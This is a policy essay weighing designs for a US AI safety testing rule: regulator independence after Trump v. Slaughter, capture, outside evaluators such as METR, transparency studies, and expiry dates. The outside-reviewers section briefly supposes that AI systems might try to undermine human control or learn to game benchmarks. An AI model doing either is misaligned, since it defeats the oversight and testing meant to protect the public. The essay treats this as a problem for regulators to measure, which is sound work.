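A regulator is independent if elected politicians cannot easily dismiss its leaders or overrule their decisions. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* gives the economic argument for independence. Governments are often tempted to change the rules after companies have spent money they cannot recover, and companies that expect this will invest less. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a testing laboratory because the law requires one, and the next president drops the requirement. A rival that delayed building one has saved $200 million. A developer that expects this will also delay, unless it believes the regulator will be able to keep the requirement in place under the next president.

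AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, says decades of evidence link such constraints on governments to more investment and better service. That evidence does not show how long safety rules survive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer case, but it may have lasted more because of the statute behind it than because of its independence.

The evidence that independence raises trust is also indirect. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 42% of 2,036 Americans surveyed in August and September 2025 trusted federal agencies to make sure that AI has proper guardrails, while 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. The agencies' distance from elections may explain the gap, but Fathom did not ask about independent agencies separately. Voters also may not notice whether an agency is independent. Burnitt and colleagues found that television news named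 a presidential administration almost as often in segments about independent agencies as in those about ordinary ones.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to give regulators independence from the president. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. The court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

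The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains how far the ruling probably reaches. In the court's view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by writing binding regulations, judging cases or suing. The president must be able to dismiss the leaders of such an agency at will. This would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that fined developers. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

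On the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The ruling concerns the US president's powers, so it does not apply to state regulators or the European Commission.

Congress can still make a federal regulator harder for one party to control. The table applies the Congressional Research Service's options to AI. The last row is based on Chief Justice John Roberts's statement that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", reported in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

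| Option | Possible use in AI regulation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | A commission cannot change its tests with too few members present | It cannot enforce them either |
| Supermajority vote | Weakening a test takes a vote from the minority party | So does strengthening one |
| Senate confirmation | Senators can reject a nominee who opposes testing | The post stays empty, or a temporary official fills it |
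| Fixed procedures | The agency must take comments and give reasons before changing a test | Urgent changes are slow too |
| Body that assists Congress | Its scientists test models and report what they find | It probably could not fine or sue anyone |

If a five-member commission needs four votes for any decision, a president's party with three seats cannot weaken the required safety tests alone. But if the president fires the other two members and leaves their seats empty, the commission cannot decide anything. The tests are still legally required, but nobody can fine a developer for skipping them.

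When a commission has too many vacancies to act, the effect on enforcement depends on the rule's default. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the vacancies suit them. If they need a certificate before release, they can't release new models, and they will press the president to fill the seats. Requiring a certificate protects enforcement much better, but it delays useful models whenever the regulator is slow.

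### How independence can invite capture

Companies also have more to gain from influencing an independent regulator. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* presents an economic model in which independence makes policy vary less between governments but gives regulators and companies more scope to collude, because the regulator stays in place when power changes hands. Suppose a lenient official saves a developer $50 million a year. That official is worth up to $100 million to the developer if they will leave in two years, and up to $500 million if they will stay for ten.

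Under some conditions in the model, the gain in stability outweighs the extra risk of capture. Much depends on who gets the first appointments. Voters can replace a president who picks friends of the industry, but if those friends have secure ten-year terms, they stay on under the next president.

Limits on moving between the regulator and the industry address part of this problem. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who owns its shares has a stronger reason. Some officials in Birhane and colleagues' news reports had kept their shares, and making officials sell them would remove an obvious reason for distrust. Direct tests of whether such limits raise trust or help rules last are hard to find.

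Banning officials from joining an AI developer after they leave the agency makes it harder to hire experts. Suppose an engineer could earn $600,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban would cost that engineer $800,000. Many of the people who understand frontier models would refuse a job on those terms, and the officials the agency could still hire might be honest but miss important findings in a test report.

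Another safeguard is a public advocate, an office that the government pays to argue the public's side before the regulator. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* provides a rationale. If capture results from too little public involvement in policy, someone has to supply it. Regulators, unlike members of Congress, do not need to keep constituents' support.

An advocate would also help with the problem Mancur Olson described, that few people will give up an afternoon to protect a small benefit. An office with a budget of $5 million would cost 260 million adults about two cents each. It could read the technical filings, question the companies' experts and take the regulator to court. This is a reason to expect advocates to work, but it isn't evidence that they do. Few members of the public would know the office existed, so it would probably improve the regulator's trustworthiness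 more than its reputation. Legislators who wanted to weaken the rule could also start by cutting the advocate's budget.

### Outside reviewers

Fathom's most quoted result is that 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 35% for the federal government. The 35% figure is for elected officials in Washington. Independent experts lead federal agencies, which would be more likely to run a testing rule, by 14 points.

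| Trusted to ensure proper guardrails | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, including from public-interest groups | 56% | 56% | 59% | 48% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| State agencies | 44% | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% | No figure | No figure | No figure |

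The gap in trust between the parties may matter more than the average level of trust. Republicans and Democrats were 3 points apart in their trust in experts and 10 points apart in their trust in federal agencies. A rule that relied on experts would have steadier public support if trust in them doesn't depend on who is president, but one survey under one president cannot establish that.

Fathom has an interest in the answer, since it promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems. Its wording also favoured the experts, because "independent" and "public interest" are both positive terms and respondents didn't have to judge a real organisation and its funders.

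The evaluator METR is an example of such a reviewer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

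These terms have already produced some public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it, so readers can at least tell when something important is missing.

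Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR runs on donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, but it also accepts free access and computing credit from the companies it assesses.

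The most serious complaint for durability is that reviewers' access is revocable, because the company can end a voluntary arrangement without anyone's vote. A statute could require the access, let a public body choose the reviewers, and pay them from a fee on developers. Leaving the final decision on a release to a government agency would be safer, since courts might object to private reviewers having that power.

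No law can yet give AI reviewers a settled standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the usual benchmarks. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that took decades to develop, but AI reviewers often have to rely on judgement, which an unhappy company or a hostile politician can dismiss more easily. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

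### Publishing decisions

Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested whether people trust a regulator more when they can see what it decides. They had 1,546 Dutch adults each read about one of three real agencies, which oversee financial markets, schools and health care.

1. Everyone read a short description of the agency's purpose. A control group read nothing else.
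2. The other participants read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules and given it a second chance.
3. They then read that the agency had later punished the organisation. Some learned only this, and others also learned how the agency had decided, why, or both.
4. Everyone rated the agency's competence, honesty and concern for the public.

People who read about the decisions trusted the agency more, by roughly 0.35 standard deviations as calculated from the published statistics. At that size, someone who had read about the decisions would be more trusting than someone who had not in about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if reading had no effect. Adding the reasons for the decisions made a further difference only for the schools inspectorate.

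The effect was clear for the schools and health inspectorates but not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that finance may be too abstract for a published decision to make people feel closer to the agency. Only 28% of participants had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator does, compared with 59% for the schools inspectorate. An AI regulator that publishes test results for dangerous capabilities would probably resemble the financial regulator.

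Participants in the experiment generally approved more of the punishment than of the second chance, so some may have trusted the agency more because it was tough rather than because it was open. An AI regulator that published a long series of second chances might get a different reaction.

In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) report less encouraging experiments. The results contradicted their expectations, and they concluded that the popular belief in transparency needs more scrutiny.

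The experiments most relevant to durability measured whether people object to decisions. *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice* (Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2018) found that people were least inclined to voice opposition when a process was both fair and transparent. When the process was unfair, more transparency did not make them object more. Publishing decisions could therefore reduce public opposition to a fair AI regulator's rules, but might not provoke the public to correct an unfair regulator. The experiments did not cover industry campaigns to repeal a rule.

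Publishing results about companies could weaken demand for the rule. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, an experiment with 5,303 people, found that a regulator's disclosures about companies can modestly raise trust in the industry it regulates. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less keen to slow AI development. If an AI regulator reports every year that models have passed their tests, people may come to think the tests are no longer necessary.

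Publicity also has a drawback inside the agency. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, that officials who worry about their careers adjust their decisions to avoid public criticism. A developer that loses a decision will complain loudly, but the people endangered by a lax decision usually do not know about it. An official who wants to avoid criticism will therefore tend to approve the model.

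### Doing the job well

Public trust may matter less than the trust of the people who can change a rule. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* (Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues) reports an experiment on 752 such people in six EU countries, including politicians, ministry and agency officials, and representatives of companies and interest groups in food safety, data protection and finance.

Each participant read about an invented energy regulator, either national or EU. An independent committee had criticised it for failing to recruit highly qualified staff, for purchasing irregularities and for applying rules too strictly without regard for differences between companies. Half the participants then read that the committee had returned a few years later and found improvement, while the other half read that it had found none.

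| Regulator | Average trust (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Improved | 6.32 |
| Did not improve | 5.18 |
| National | 5.84 |
| EU | 5.68 |

The improvement made a difference of 0.6 standard deviations in trust. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the first group would be more trusting about 66 times out of 100. The small gap between the national and EU regulators could easily be due to chance. Public officials and companies reacted in much the same way.

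This is the strongest effect on trust in any of these experiments, and it supports O'Neill's advice to work on trustworthiness first. But the scenario combined better staff, cleaner purchasing and a less rigid approach to companies, so we can't tell which change people valued. A company might have welcomed only the less rigid approach. Everyone also read the original criticism, so we can't tell whether a regulator gains or loses trust by inviting an inspection.

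Good performance may improve the regulator's reputation more than it protects the rule, since Ragusa found that Congress rarely seems to repeal laws because they work badly. Performing well is also expensive, because an AI regulator must compete with developers for engineers. Still, many opponents would like to argue that the regulator is incompetent, and they lose that argument if it employs competent people and can prove it.

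### Explaining failures

Sooner or later an AI regulator will approve something it should have stopped. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agency should respond to such a failure. The researchers showed 1,568 Danish adults realistic news stories about regulatory failures. In a control version, nobody had asked the agency for a comment. In the others, the agency stayed silent, made an excuse, justified what it had done, apologised or promised action.

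| Story | Responses that clearly beat silence |
|---|---|
| Lax food regulation: pesticides on broccoli poison people | Justification |
| Lax data protection: hackers steal data from an unsecured hospital server | Promise of action |
| Lax financial regulation: a bank's computer failure leads it to overcharge customers | Justification; promise of action |
| Excessive financial regulation | None |

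Excuses and apologies did not clearly produce more trust than silence in any of the stories. Even the better responses mostly produced no more trust than the control version, so their main use may be to avoid the damage from an apparent refusal to comment.

The last row is the most worrying for an AI regulator. People who think a regulator overreaches are the most likely to want its rules repealed, and nothing the Danish agency said about excessive regulation made a significant difference. An AI regulator facing that complaint would probably do better to change the requirement than to explain it better. But Aleksovska and colleagues tested overregulation only in finance, and trust in the regulator was almost the same whether the control story described too much regulation or too little.

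### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. An assembly on AI might recommend how much risk the public should accept from a new model, a question on which engineers have no special authority. Its members would not need donations or votes, which should make their conclusions harder to portray as the work of companies or a party.

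A citizens' assembly on an AI safety rule would have to persuade people who took no part in it, since they are almost everyone the rule would affect. Evidence from Ireland and Canada on whether assemblies can do this is mixed. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and about 66% of voters agreed in 2018. But opinion had already been moving that way, so the assembly may have done more to encourage politicians to hold a vote than to change anyone's mind.

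In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the following year, just short of the 60% the government required. Whatever authority the assembly had given the proposal was gone by 2009, when support for the same system fell to 39% in a second referendum.

Neither case involved a regulator or a technical safety rule. An assembly also takes months, and AI can change a good deal in that time. If a legislature then ignores the recommendations, people who followed the process will have a new reason for distrust.

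### Support from both parties

A rule with sponsors from both parties is probably harder to present as one side's project, though nobody has tested the same AI rule under different party labels. There is better evidence on durability, which shows that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only the majority party supported.

Sponsors usually win the extra votes by weakening the rule, as Colorado's sponsors did in 2026, so a rule can become very hard to repeal because it now requires little.

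### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date ends a rule automatically unless the legislature renews it. People who fear that a regulator will abuse its powers may accept a temporary rule even if they would reject a permanent one. Pennsylvania's voters showed some support for such limits when they put a deadline on their governor's disaster declarations.

An expiry date, though, makes a rule easier for its opponents to end. Supporters of a US statute with an expiry date have to get a renewal through both chambers of Congress and past the president, while opponents only need to block the renewal.

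A federal programme that required security measures at high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 after one senator objected to passing its extension quickly. The House had voted 409–1 for the extension, and the industry's main trade group wanted the programme to continue.

Expiry dates do less harm when a lapse would hurt somebody powerful. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years and has done so each time. A lapse would slow the reviews, so the companies would wait longer to sell their drugs.

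An expiry date might reassure opponents of an AI rule, but it could also make the rule less likely to last. In a hypothetical example, a permanent rule with a 2% risk of repeal each year has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. If the rule must also be renewed after five years, and renewal has a 70% chance, its chance of lasting ten years falls to about 57%. Even if the expiry date reassured opponents enough that they never tried to repeal the rule early, that chance would be only 70%.

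The expiry date might still be worth accepting if the rule could not pass without it. Suppose the permanent version has a 40% chance of becoming law and the temporary one has a 60% chance. The chance that a rule is in force ten years later is then about 33% for the permanent version and 34% for the temporary one.

A compulsory review avoids much of the danger of an expiry date. The law could order an independent evaluation every three years and a vote in Congress on any changes it recommended. The rule would stay in force if Congress did nothing. This would reassure sceptics less than an expiry date does. Opponents could still organise around the review date, but they would need to win the vote.

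### Groups with a stake in the rule

Patashnik's theory is that reforms last when people have invested in them. If he is right, a testing rule that gave some groups a reason to defend it would be harder to repeal. Licensed auditors would have a reason, because they would lose business if Congress repealed the rule. Developers would defend it too if certifying a model gave them something valuable, such as protection from certain lawsuits.

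These arrangements are among the most promising for durability but the worst for trust. Verasight found that many Americans already suspect that the rules AI companies propose mainly serve the companies. Many of them would see a law that shields certified models from lawsuits as proof. The auditors would also have a reason to defend tests that no longer detect anything, and the rule could then start to serve the industry instead of the public.

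### One testing rule, designed twice

Suppose Congress wants developers to test frontier models before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. One team of drafters tries to make the rule trusted, and another tries to make it hard to repeal.

| Choice | Designed for trust | Designed to resist repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Scientists whom the agency picks by lot from a qualified pool | Licensed auditors whom the developer hires |
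| If the agency does nothing | The developer may release the model after 60 days | The developer cannot release the model |
| Funding | Congress votes on it every year | Fees from developers, with no annual vote |
| Publication | Every decision, with reasons | A yearly summary |
| Staff | No shares in AI companies; two-year ban on joining one | No shares in AI companies |
| End date | Five years, unless Congress renews the rule | None |
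| Benefit for developers | None | Certified models get some protection from lawsuits |

If a president who opposes the rule takes office and fires the agency's leaders, as Trump v. Slaughter allows, the trusted version fails almost at once. Nobody is left to object, so developers release their models after 60 days, and Congress can cut the budget at its next vote. Under the other version, releases stop until someone signs the certificates, so the companies demand new leaders. The president can still appoint people who will certify anything, in which case the rule would survive as a formality.

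If a certified model then helped criminals shut down a hospital network, the agency under the trusted version could point to its published reasons and promise specific changes, which is roughly what worked best in Denmark. Under the other version, the public would learn that the developer chose its own auditor and that the hospital might be unable to sue. Many people would conclude that the companies had written the law, and they might demand a stricter one or decide that this one isn't worth defending.

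Finally, testing delays a model that doctors want, and the agency faces an accusation of overreach that it cannot explain away. If this happens shortly before the trusted version's five-year deadline, opponents can end the rule just by blocking its renewal. The other version has no deadline, and its auditors and certified developers would probably lobby to keep it.

A better rule would combine parts of both versions. It would ban release without a certificate, be funded by fees and have no expiry date, like the version that resists repeal. It would also require decisions to be published and the agency to assign reviewers, as the trusted version does. It would add a compulsory review every three years and leave out the protection from lawsuits, which damages trust most.

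Leaving out that protection also removes developers' main reason to support the rule, so the combined version would be harder to pass than the version designed to resist repeal. It would also need a safeguard against a president who appoints officials to approve every model. Congress could require the agency to publish how many models pass and fail, and let a public advocate challenge a certificate in court. A judge could then ask to see the test results, no matter who was running the agency.
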